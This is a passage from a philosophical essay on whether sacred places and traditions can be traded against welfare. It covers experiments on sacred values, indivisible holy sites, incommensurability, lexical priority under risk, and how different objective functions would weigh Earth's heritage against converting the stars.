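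All the participants opposed the compromises the researchers described, but only some treated the issue as sacred, meaning they would reject any trade for peace, however much it would benefit their own people. By this test, 46 per cent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and about 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

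Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical two-state peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version asked for a painful concession, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and one from each looked like this:

| Group | Basic deal | Added material offer | Added symbolic concession |
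|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
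| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Offers of material benefits reduced opposition among people who disliked the compromise but did not regard the issue as sacred. Those who did regard it as sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. They also became angrier in other versions, where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity.

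The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, though they were meant to have no material value. Under the settlers' deal, for example, no refugees would return in any case, so the Palestinians would be giving up only a claim. Among settlers who held the land sacred, this concession cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter of the odds under the basic deal. If half of them had felt that way under the basic deal, about a fifth would have done so under the symbolic one. Among the corresponding students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that the refugees would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Participants did not seem to think that the symbolic concessions made the deals more likely to succeed, so this does not explain why they objected less.

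Participants were randomly assigned a deal to read, so the added offers probably caused these differences. It is less clear that sacredness explains why money had opposite effects on different people, because beliefs can't be randomly assigned, and those who held the land sacred may also have been more suspicious of whoever was paying. The deals were also hypothetical, so people could sound defiant without consequences, and one result, the average effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence, was statistically weak.

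However, interviews with leaders suggest the same thing. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return, which his side held sacred.

Most of the later evidence comes from the same circle of researchers, and Atran (2025) reviews it in *What Sustains Wars*. In Iran, sanctions against the nuclear programme increased support for the programme among some mainly rural government supporters, who saw it as a sacred mission. Other studies offered participants real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it, and the researchers took a refusal as one sign of a sacred value. They also found that people who felt socially excluded began to treat some values as sacred that they had previously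 considered only important. If so, a government that excludes residents in order to buy their land may make them less willing to sell.

Atran rejects the "pseudo-sacred" label because people in real conflicts have fought and died for such values. Their deaths show great commitment, but they do not quite answer Baron, because someone who dies for a holy city has put it above his own life and might still have surrendered it to save a million others.

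These findings are useful to anyone negotiating over a sacred place. Planners who wanted to dismantle the Moon might do worse by offering the Navajo ten thousand new moons in return than by offering nothing. But the findings do not establish whether the Navajo are right about the Moon. Atran's group surveyed people in Taiwan who would be among the first to respond to an invasion, and found that 49 per cent held democracy sacred and felt at one with their country. About a third of residents in two Moroccan neighbourhoods were similarly devoted to strict Islamic law and to a close group of comrades. The two groups cannot both be right about how to govern a country, so the strength of a commitment is a poor guide to its truth.

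Psychology cannot show that such beliefs are false either. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, traces the sense of the sacred to disgust, which evolved to protect people from disease. McPherson objects that this leaves out the central part of the experience, that the thing seems worthy of reverence. Even if Haidt is right about where the sense of the sacred came from, that does not settle whether anything deserves reverence, just as we cannot learn what is in front of our eyes from how eyes evolved. His account does weaken the argument that treats a feeling of horror as evidence for such beliefs, because it offers another explanation for the feeling.

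### Places that two faiths claim

Reverence can be most dangerous when two communities revere the same place. The hill that Jews call the Temple Mount is the holiest place in Judaism, and their two ancient temples stood there. Muslims call it the Noble Sanctuary and believe that Muhammad ascended to heaven from there. It contains the Dome of the Rock and the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Since 1967 Israel has controlled access while an Islamic trust has run the site, and under the traditional arrangement only Muslims may pray there.

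The political scientist Ron Hassner explains in *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009) why sacred places are so hard to divide. Disputed goods usually allow some compromise. Two heirs can split a field, agree on a vague boundary and settle it later, or let one take the field and the other the house. According to Hassner, a sacred place allows none of these compromises. Believers see it as a coherent whole, so to them half of it is worth much less than half the value of the whole. Scripture, ritual or the buildings themselves fix its boundaries, which leaves little room for vagueness. And it is unique, so nothing else can compensate whoever gives it up. This helps explain why attempts to partition shared shrines have so often failed.

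Hassner adds that the danger is greatest when a place is central to a faith that has strict rules about who may enter and how they must behave. A visitor who breaks those rules desecrates the place by being there, even if he came to worship. Some communities therefore cannot share a site simply by taking turns.

Economists and political theorists tend to doubt that anything is indivisible by nature. Atran cites James Fearon, who argued that domestic politics can make issues "effectively indivisible", such as when no leader could give way and stay in power. Atran thinks the emotional force of sacred places has the same effect. On both accounts, the obstacle to dividing a place lies in people's attitudes and institutions, so it could change. A believer may answer that these attitudes are a response to what the place really is.

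Ordinary people may also be more flexible than their leaders or their most devoted neighbours. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) reports a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians on 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo, and the elements they had in common included unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone. This lets everyone use a site without deciding whose it is. However, a general sample can hide a minority who would fight any such arrangement, and the study found that exposure to violence made agreement harder.

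Hassner puts more hope in religious leaders, because they can reinterpret the rules that make a place hard to share, which politicians cannot do alone. When rebels seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, the Saudi government obtained a ruling from its senior clerics before sending in troops, because Islamic law normally forbids fighting there. After Israel captured the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 1967, its chief rabbis told Jews not to go up to it, because nobody knows exactly where the temple's innermost chamber stood and a visitor who was not ritually pure might step on it. As a result, many observant Jews stayed away for decades out of reverence for the hill, which they considered no less holy and no less theirs than before.

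## Whether these values can be compared with welfare

People who revere a hill can decline to say how much welfare it is worth. Planners who have to decide what to do with the hill would like to know, but there may be no answer. Perhaps no unit measures both holiness and welfare. Perhaps, in some cases, keeping the hill is neither better nor worse than using it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though people often infer it.

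### Ranking without a common unit

The idea that two things can lack a common measure goes back to the Pythagoreans in ancient Greece, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is clearly longer. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends calling two values "incommensurable" if no unit measures both. We can still rank things that have those values. Beckerman and Pasek (1997), in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, observe that someone can believe Picasso was a better painter than Klee without having a unit of merit in painting.

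Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Some writers also call such options "incommensurable". Whether one option is better depends on what we are comparing them for. A cathedral and a hospital are easy to compare as places to have a broken leg set, but it is harder to say which is better all things considered.

Chang doubts that we can rank values in the abstract. A human life seems obviously more important than a good meal, but a doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day may work only 16 and spend some of the remaining time eating well, without misjudging the value of either. Similarly, "welfare matters more than tradition" is too general to settle much, because the comparison depends on how much welfare is at stake and which tradition.

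### The festival and the clinic

Suppose a village has held a spring festival in the same meadow for six hundred years. A dam would flood the meadow and end the festival, but it would also pay for a clinic. After subtracting the welfare the villagers would lose by missing the festival, the clinic would give them 1,000 extra years of healthy life in total. Someone who values the tradition apart from its effect on welfare might think hard about this and conclude that neither option is better. A slightly larger clinic that provided 1,010 years would be a real improvement on the first, but this person may still conclude that neither it nor keeping the festival is better.

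1. Neither the festival nor the 1,000-year clinic is better than the other.
2. The 1,010-year clinic is better than the 1,000-year clinic.
3. The 1,010-year clinic is not better than the festival.
4. If the festival and the 1,000-year clinic were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The 1,010-year clinic would then be better than the festival, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.

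Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which someone has to choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better would not settle the choice.

A critic could reply that one option really is better and the person can't tell which. This seems right in many cases, since few people know how a clinic or a festival will turn out. But she might know every relevant fact and still not find either option better. The critic would then have to say that she lacks moral knowledge, and that a wiser person would see that 1,000 years is slightly too few or slightly too many. The argument can't rule this out, because it relies on trusting her judgement in steps 1 and 3.

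Even if she is right, the size of the gain could sometimes settle the choice. Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, describes a person who would lose a beautiful copse to a new road. A large enough payment would more than make up for the loss, but over a wide range of smaller payments, neither keeping the copse nor accepting the road and the money is better. In the village, a gain of 200 years of healthy life might clearly be too small, and 5,000 clearly large enough.

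### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Raz accepts the conclusion at face value. Within the range, there are good reasons for keeping the festival and good reasons for building the clinic, and neither set defeats the other.

Chang thinks that the festival and the clinic may be comparable, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone who has hardly any talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable. If so, we can work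 back up the series one sculptor at a time, and Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. In the same way, we could shrink the clinic until it provided a single day of healthy life, which is clearly worse than the festival, and then work back up to 1,000 years.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague in the way "heap" is, so we can't trust a long chain of small steps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang anticipated this objection and denies that her argument depends on vagueness.

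John Broome thinks vagueness explains the original puzzle. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are. On his view, it may also be neither true nor false that the 1,000-year clinic is better than the festival. Espinoza (2008) agrees in *The small improvement argument* that the small-improvement argument can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from strict incomparability.

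Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. The range where neither option is better presumably has vague edges. For a clinic near the upper edge, providing 4,000 years, it would be neither true nor false that the clinic is better than the festival, but plainly false that the festival is better than the clinic. Broome thinks that if one claim is false and the opposite claim is not false, the opposite claim must be true. The clinic would then be definitely better, and the edge would not be vague. Since vague edges are hard to deny, he gives up the range of strict incomparability instead. The weak point is this rule, which he calls the collapsing principle. Critics have produced many counterexamples to it.

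The dispute makes some practical difference. If the problem is vagueness, a community could draw the line itself without getting anything wrong, much as countries choose an age at which adulthood begins. If Raz is right, it could still draw a line, but doing so would not make either option better.

None of these accounts gives a tradition much protection against a very large gain in welfare. Hesitating between the festival and a clinic that provides 1,000 years of healthy life is no evidence that one would hesitate if the clinic provided a billion. The hesitation would last only if the two stayed on a par however much the welfare increased. Chang admits that this is generally implausible, because two careers may be on a par and yet a large enough pay rise would make one of them better. She thinks parity might persist in some comparisons between populations, where life gets slightly worse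 as the number of people grows. Anyone who wants to protect the festival against every possible gain needs a separate argument that tradition and welfare also stay on a par.

### Friendship, money and temples

Raz's idea about refusing comparisons, which Tetlock and his colleagues borrowed, does not depend on amounts. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that believing this kind of companionship can't be compared with money is part of being able to have it. He does not think that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. In his view, such a person has only chosen a kind of life, perhaps a fulfilling one, that leaves out companionship.

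A religious community might say the same about its temple. Belonging to the community may partly mean treating the temple as something nobody could buy, so a member who named a price would show that she no longer belonged in the same way. This seems to describe many believers fairly, but it gives much less guidance to planners who are not believers. If I refuse to put a price on my friend, a hospital can still decide whether to treat her or two other patients first. It isn't her friend, so it can compare the patients without betraying a friendship.

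Raz also contrasts the paid separation with a well-paid job abroad that keeps a couple apart for the same time. Taking the job may be acceptable if the spouse agrees. The money and the month apart are the same, but the person sells the separation in the first case and accepts it for the sake of something else in the second. If temples are similar, believers could refuse every offer to buy theirs and still consent to moving it to make room for a reservoir that would save a city from drought. Raz's argument would then rule out treating the temple as something for sale, but leave open whether welfare could ever justify losing it.

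Chang also argues that if friendship and money were incomparable, giving up money for a friend should seem as odd as giving up a friend for money, because incomparability is the same in both directions. But only giving up a friend for money offends us. She concludes that people who refuse that trade are making an emphatic comparison, in which friendship ranks far above money. She also objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. This matters a great deal over long periods, because if the convention of treating temples as priceless died out, so would this reason for not comparing them with anything.

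Elizabeth Anderson reaches a conclusion similar to Raz's by a different argument. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks it would be strange for her to work out whether her mother or the friendship has more value. She would ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend. Planners could likewise ask what they owe to the people who worship at a temple and to the people who need a clinic. I can know that I owe more to a drowning child than to a neighbour expecting me for lunch without working out the value of either person. But if both obligations are serious and the planners can meet only one, they still have to decide which is stronger. Chang points out that we sometimes do need the comparisons that Anderson thinks pointless.

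### Whether choosing proves that we can compare

Many economists would find these arguments too subtle and would point again to the money spent on cathedral roofs. If a roof costs £2 million and £20,000 buys one year of healthy life, a government that pays for the roof gives up 100 years of healthy life, and has apparently judged the roof to be worth at least as much as those years.

Beckerman and Pasek accept part of this argument. They think critics of environmental economics give too little attention to the fact that resources are limited. A debate about whether evolution happened doesn't take resources from other needs, but protecting a valley leaves less for medicine, schools and housing, which have moral claims of their own. They see no reason why the valley should automatically take priority. But they deny that our choices reveal a common measure. Suppose a tourist smashes a famous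 Canova sculpture and cheerfully pays £8 million, more than its latest market price. Most people would feel that he had not made up for the loss, even though a museum might reasonably have sold the sculpture to another museum for less.

Aldred (1994), in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, uses an argument from the philosopher Isaac Levi to show that a person can choose without having resolved the conflict between her values. An economist might object that we need only a ranking, and that choosing proves we had one. But even if we can describe her choice afterwards as if she had ranked the options, she may have formed the ranking only by choosing. For example, someone who chooses to play the clarinet rather than practise law need not have discovered that music was already better for her.

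We can't tell from a single choice which description is right. Further choices help a little. Suppose the same government refuses to spend £500,000 on an equally fine roof elsewhere, even though this would have meant giving up only 25 years of healthy life. It may have made a mistake or changed its mind. But both decisions could also have fallen within a range where neither option was better, so the government could rationally have decided either way. The range can't be unlimited, though. A government that would give up 100 healthy years for a roof, but would think it mad to give up a million, has made at least one comparison.

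Beckerman and Pasek also cite a report that up to half of the respondents in some surveys become very angry when asked how much money they would take to accept damage to the environment. Like the outrage in the experiments on taboo trades, this anger may express a comparison as easily as a refusal to make one. Christmas (2017), in *Incommensurability and Property Rights in the Natural Environment*, blames the surveys, arguing that values people can't price threaten only the "shadow prices" analysts invent for things nobody sells. He argues that in a real market, owners can act on their commitments, including by refusing to sell, and prices form without anyone measuring everything on one scale. This may be a good way to settle who uses a forest, but it requires sacred places to have owners, and it would not tell planners whether the outcome was better.

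### Absolute priority and small risks

Some defenders of sacred places think that a sacred place is always more important than welfare, rather than incomparable with it. This view is called lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Lexical priority has the same trouble with risk as absolute rights and infinite value. Suppose planners rank options by the chance that a shrine survives, and consider expected gains in welfare only to break ties. They would have to reject a satellite that would provide a billion billion years of healthy life if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing into the shrine.

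- No launch: survival chance 1, welfare gain 0.
- Launch: survival chance 0.999999999, welfare gain 10¹⁸ years.

The first number is higher without the launch, so the planners must cancel it, however large the gain. They would also have to close every hospital if the money saved would pay for a guard who made the shrine one part in a billion safer. Welfare would count only when two options were exactly equally safe for the shrine, which would hardly ever happen.

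A very high but finite value leads to different decisions. If losing the shrine is as bad as losing a trillion years of healthy life, a one-in-a-billion risk to it is as bad as losing 1,000 years. The planners would launch the satellite without hesitation, but they would think carefully about building the village clinic if construction put the shrine at the same risk.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that theories with lexical priority face three unattractive possibilities. If the priority applies only when a loss is certain, it becomes irrelevant, since nothing is certain. If it applies to every risk, it becomes absurdly demanding. If it applies only above some level of risk, it can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. For example, suppose the limit is one in a million and two launches each have a 0.7-in-a-million chance of destroying a shrine.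 Each launch is permissible alone, but the pair is forbidden because the combined risk is about 1.4 in a million. Planners could therefore get a forbidden programme approved by submitting it in small enough parts.

One could instead limit the total risk from everything the civilisation ever does, so that planners can't avoid the limit by dividing up their programmes. But if a civilisation expects to survive for a million years and accepts a one-in-a-million risk to the shrine over that whole time, the risk can average only one in a trillion per year, and the rule is absurdly demanding again.

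Another proposal is to ignore tiny risks altogether, as most of us ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite when we go for a walk. The result would then depend on how the planners described the risks. Suppose a falling satellite might hit the shrine on any of a thousand days, with a one in two billion chance on each. If the planners rounded each chance down to zero, they would ignore a total risk of one in two million. They can avoid this by adding up all the ways the shrine might be destroyed before rounding. Even then, a risk just below the limit would be ignored while a slightly larger one would outweigh all the welfare in the universe, and it is hard to see what could justify such a jump.

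In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2020) argues that theories with lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses the same structure to represent caution about severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. Lexical priority is easier to accept for preventing a climate catastrophe, which would itself destroy an enormous amount of welfare, than for protecting a shrine, which would need a different justification.

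A different kind of threshold limits how much welfare the shrine can outweigh. According to Chang, moderate believers in moral duties take a similar view of lying and stealing, which they think are wrong until the stakes are as high as a nuclear holocaust. The shrine might, for example, take priority over any gain of up to a trillion years of healthy life. If the planners then reduce its weight in proportion to the risk, they are again giving it a very high finite value. This seems to me the most sensible form of the view, but a project to convert a galaxy could easily offer more than a trillion years.

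### Choosing with an incomplete ranking

If tradition and welfare can be compared only in some cases, a civilisation can still make some progress. For example, a region with 100 sacred places might have four possible plans, with welfare measured in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Sacred places kept | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 75 |
| D | 0 | 100 |

Nobody who cares about either value should choose plan C, because B is better in both respects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen distinguishes optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means choosing one that no other option beats. Choosing A, B or D would meet the weaker standard, maximising.

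People who can't agree on an exact rate of exchange may still agree on limits. If everyone accepts that keeping a sacred place is worth between 0.4 and 2 units of welfare, plan B scores higher than D at every rate in that range. At 0.4, B scores 104 and D scores 100. Plan A scores less than B at the bottom of the range and more at the top, so neither A nor B is ruled out. A single score for each plan could not represent this partial ranking, though the philosopher Rabinowicz notes that lists of numbers might.

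Choosing between A and B requires a further rule. Tossing a coin seems harmless, and Broome thinks that in a single isolated choice there is no practical difference between incomparable options and equal ones. But recording A and B as equal would be a mistake, because adding one unit of welfare to B would then make it better than A. Aldred adds that people may not recognise incomparable options and may arbitrarily declare one better.

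A series of choices can go wrong even if each choice is permissible. The villagers might give up their festival for the clinic, since neither is better. Before construction starts, somebody offers to restore the festival without its boat procession if they give up the clinic. This shorter festival is also incomparable with the clinic, so it is permissible for them to accept. They have then lost the procession and gained nothing.

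Broome answers that by choosing the clinic over the full festival, the villagers also chose it over any lesser festival, and should stick to that unless they disown their earlier decision. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one and thereby give ourselves a new reason to stay with it. Others point out that a career is worth little to someone who keeps switching, and the same is true of a tradition that stops and restarts with every vote. These answers work best for a person or village that remembers its earlier choices, but a later generation might not feel bound by a commitment it never made.

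Caspar Hare devised a puzzle about making such comparisons under uncertainty. Someone has tossed a coin and hidden the result. Under one plan, heads means the festival with better lanterns and tails means the clinic with a better waiting room. Under the other, heads means the ordinary clinic and tails means the ordinary festival. The first plan looks preferable because it offers the same even chance of a festival or a clinic, with a small improvement either way. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the first plan's result is not better than the second's. Hare would choose the first plan, but philosophers disagree.

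An individual can often settle such matters by asking what kind of person she wants to be. Beckerman and Pasek doubt that a society can. Its decisions create losers, who may reasonably want a rule they can recognise as fair and that officials and pressure groups can't bend to suit themselves.

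## How the values can be written into an objective, and what scale does to them

A society could give its planners an objective function that counts freedom, traditions and sacred places as well as welfare. A formula would leave them less room to bend the rules than most other wording. Baum (2016) notes in *The Ethics of Outer Space* that such a society could even value lifeless planets for their own sake, though he thinks only experience matters. The society would still have to decide how the formula combines these values, and that choice may greatly change what the planners do.

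### Adding and multiplying

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. The planners score each value, multiply the score by a weight for its importance, and add the results:

V = aW + bF + cH

One objective adds welfare (W), freedom (F) and heritage (H), meaning the traditions and sacred places that survive. Adding works well for goods that come in many similar units and that people will trade at a steady rate, such as hectares of ordinary woodland. It works less well for heritage, because it counts destroying the last of a hundred shrines as no worse than destroying the first. Maximizing a sum also tends to produce all-or-nothing plans. If any star yields 10 units of value when used for welfare and 9 when used for freedom, planners who maximize the sum will use every star for welfare.

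A product, V = W × F × H, suits values that depend on each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that happiness, autonomy and diversity might depend on each other in this way, since a future of happy, free people who are all alike, or of happy, varied people who lack autonomy, could fall far short of ideal.

The two formulas can rank the same pair of futures differently. Suppose the first future scores 1.0 for welfare and 0.3 for freedom, while the second scores 0.6 for both.

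| Formula | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Sum, with freedom scores doubled | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Product, with 1 added to freedom scores | 1.30 | 0.96 |

The last two rows show what each formula assumes. Doubling the freedom scores reverses the sum's ranking, so anyone who uses a sum needs a rate of exchange between freedom and welfare. Doubling them doesn't affect the product's ranking, because it doubles the result for both futures. But adding 1 to the freedom scores reverses the product's ranking, so anyone who uses a product has to know what counts as no freedom at all. A life entirely under someone else's control might qualify. It is harder to say what no tradition would be, since any society that lasts a few generations has some customs.

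Multiplying the values together also means that a zero on any one of them makes the total zero. A future that scores zero on heritage then ranks no higher than extinction, however happy and free its people are, and few people who love old temples believe that. Negative scores cause an even worse problem, because misery at −2 and oppression at −3 multiply to +6.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to explain how a future could seem wonderful and still fall far short of the best. The model treats the future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average product of N factors is 0.5ᴺ. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and even the 99.9th-percentile future scores only about 0.48. A single low factor can make the product very low. In *Better Futures*, the collection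 that includes their essay, MacAskill (2025) gives an example with six factors, five of them at 0.87 or above and one at 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. If heritage were the weak factor, a civilisation that did very well at everything else would lose nearly all its value by keeping almost nothing old.

These figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. People dislike being ordered about, so freedom and happiness may well rise and fall together. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would score about 0.17, more than five times what it scores if they are independent. The case for multiplying the factors at all is also only suggestive. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if several factors multiplied, and that chronic pain can spoil an otherwise good life. But health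 and money are largely means to a good life. Someone who values tradition for its own sake could think that losing it subtracts a fixed amount from a future's value, rather than removing most of the value of everything else.

### Ceilings, limits and names

A third kind of formula gives heritage a ceiling:

V = W + B × h/(h + 1)

where h is the number of sacred places that survive and B is the most that heritage can ever be worth. This suits values that one can have enough of. Heritage is a plausible example because the Earth contains only so many old things, and easygoing liberals think of freedom in a similar way. The distortion is that the first shrine provides half of the maximum, while the hundredth adds only about a ten-thousandth of it. The people who worship at the hundredth shrine do not think of it as the hundredth.

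Planners could instead maximise welfare on condition that at least 60 sacred places survive. Such a constraint suits sacred values because planners may not break it for any gain in welfare. But they have no reason to keep more than 60 places, so they will keep only the 60 whose survival reduces welfare least.

A constraint on outcomes may require the planners to lock up innocent people who seem likely to destroy a shrine, so it is not a side constraint in Nozick's sense. If it must be met with certainty, it has the same problem with small risks as lexical priority.

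The remaining option is a term for one named object, such as k units of value if Chartres Cathedral is still standing. This comes closest to Cohen's particular valuing, because a perfect copy would add nothing. But somebody has to list the objects, and anything left out gets no weight, including every tradition that begins after the list is finished. They also have to say what counts as the same thing. At Ise, they would have to name the practice of rebuilding the shrine rather than the present building. Planners could then satisfy the term by paying a few carpenters who no longer saw any point in the work.

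A comment in *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an online discussion, suggests representing tradition as a pattern across people. It starts from a rule that evaluates a population as if one person lived all the lives in it. If that person would value keeping the same religion throughout, the rule implies that, other things being equal, it is better for Alice and Bob to share a religion than to have different ones. This captures some of the appeal of doing what others did before us. But the rule would favor any shared religion, so planners could score well by converting everyone to a new one.

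### One star among 2 × 10²¹

With 2 × 10¹⁰ galaxies of 10¹¹ stars each, the Sun is about 5 × 10⁻²² of the stars within reach. If welfare grows in proportion to the number of stars a civilisation uses, sparing the solar system would reduce total welfare by that fraction. The same fraction of global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, is about one fifty-thousandth of a cent, so refusing to spare the solar system would seem absurdly mean.

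However, planners who maximise a sum compare absolute amounts, not fractions. Let N be the number of stars, w the welfare that converting one star would produce, and B the upper limit on the value of everything old on Earth. For simplicity, suppose the spared solar system contributes only B.

- Converting everything yields Nw.
- Sparing the solar system yields at most (N − 1)w + B.

The other N − 1 stars contribute the same amount either way, so they cancel out, and sparing the solar system can be better only if B is greater than w. Planners with 2 × 10²¹ stars therefore have no more reason to spare it than planners with one.

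Baum's figures suggest how large w might be. A Dyson swarm, a set of structures that collects a star's light, could support a civilisation a billion times larger than the Earth can. If the Earth can support ten billion people, a swarm around the Sun could support 10¹⁹, who would live a total of 10²⁸ years over a billion years. A million old shrines on Earth, each worth a trillion years of healthy life, would together be worth 10¹⁸ years. That is ten billion times less than the swarm's total, so a heritage term that would dominate any ordinary planning decision makes no difference here.

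A product gives the opposite result. Suppose V = W × H, and converting the solar system would halve H. Sparing it gives up 5 × 10⁻²² of the welfare and leaves V about twice as high as converting it would, so the planners should spare it. The fraction of welfare lost does matter in this formula. But the formula also implies that the planners should be willing to give up the welfare of almost ten billion galaxies to prevent the same loss of heritage. It is hard to see why Chartres should become more valuable each time someone settles another galaxy, even if the inhabitants have never heard of it.

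The fraction can also matter if the planners have to bargain with people who care about Earth, or if welfare itself has a ceiling. Suppose using r stars for welfare is worth r/(r + 1). The last of 2 × 10²¹ stars then adds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴³ of the maximum, and almost any value placed on Earth's heritage exceeds that, so a ceiling on welfare would protect Earth much more reliably than a high ceiling on heritage.

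Without a ceiling on welfare, traditional communities would fare no better around other stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than almost any others. They cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Ratings from memory are weak evidence about what future minds could feel. But if a society of pilgrims and monks produced even a tenth as much value per star as the best arrangement, filling a galaxy with them would lose 90 per cent of the value it could have produced.

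Some non-welfarist values grow with scale just as welfare does. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature preserve. If every untouched star has value, the total grows with the number of stars. The planners then have to compare the value of an untouched star with that of a converted one, and will reach the same answer for nearly every star.

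### A ceiling over the whole universe

Whether a ceiling on welfare would help depends on what it covers. The most natural version limits the value of the universe as a whole, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this version behaves almost as if there were no ceiling. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny share of the whole, which may be infinite. The whole probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so ours can change the total only slightly, and over a small enough change any smooth curve relating welfare to value is almost straight.

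Suppose r star systems full of flourishing lives have a total value of r/(r + 1). If the universe is otherwise empty, the first system we fill adds 0.5 and the second adds about 0.17, so the second matters much less. If 999 such systems already exist elsewhere, our first adds 0.000000999 and our second adds 0.000000997. The second is worth almost exactly as much as the first, so we have no reason to stop at one. This argument depends on there being other civilisations, and if we are alone, the ceiling works as intended.

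How the ceiling affects heritage depends on where it goes in the formula. Suppose the planners add up welfare and heritage and then apply the ceiling to the total. The outcome with the larger sum still has the larger value, so the ceiling makes no difference when the planners know what each plan will bring about, and can affect only their attitude to gambles.

The objective might instead put a ceiling on the value of heritage across the whole universe and leave welfare without one. If other civilisations have old temples too, that value is already close to its maximum, and ours add very little. Earth's heritage would then count for even less than under a ceiling for Earth alone.

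The result reverses if the ceiling applies to welfare and a term for Earth's own heritage stands outside it. Suppose 10³⁰ flourishing systems exist elsewhere. Our 2 × 10²¹ stars could then add only about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ of the maximum, so a heritage term worth a millionth of the maximum would outweigh them all. Each star still adds almost as much as the last, but the amount is tiny. Defenders of heritage might hesitate to rely on this argument, since it makes Chartres more important than all the happiness we could ever create only because distant strangers are already happy.

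The argument applies more strongly to freedom than to Earth's heritage, because other civilisations presumably have some freedom too. If an easygoing liberal's ceiling covers the whole universe, and there is already much freedom elsewhere, the ceiling no longer gives her a reason to stop, so she should favour creating as many free people as she can.

She might try to avoid this by caring about how free people are on average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that averaging does not avoid the problem when there is a large background population that our choices do not affect. Their result concerns average welfare, but the same arithmetic applies to freedom. Suppose we can create either 10 people with a freedom score of 8 or 100 people with a score of 6. If nobody else exists, the first group has the higher average. But if at least 29 other people exist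 with a score of 5, creating the larger group produces the higher overall average. With a large enough background population, maximising the average amounts to maximising the sum of how far each new person's score is above the background average, so the number of people created matters again.

One way to keep a low ceiling is to apply it only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that we can then end up ranking one plan above another even though it gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A cautious plan adds 10 in either case, so the total is 10 or 20. A bold plan adds 20 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the total is 20 or 11. The bold plan is better for the universe, because both plans have an even chance of a total of 20, and otherwise the bold plan gives 11 and the cautious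 plan 10. But if humanity adds r and we score that as r/(r + 1), the cautious plan averages 0.91 and the bold plan only 0.73. This is a serious fault in a theory of what would be best for the universe, but it should worry someone attached to Chartres much less, because her attachment need not be a view about the universe as a whole.

A liberal who adopts a low ceiling of this kind also has to decide how oppression counts. Suppose one free solar system gets us halfway to the ceiling, and oppression has a separate limit of the same size. One enslaved system then gets us halfway to the worst possible score. Even if everyone around the other stars were free, that one system would cancel about half the value of their freedom. The planners would have a strong reason to police every settlement for the first case of slavery, but hardly any reason to prevent the thousandth.

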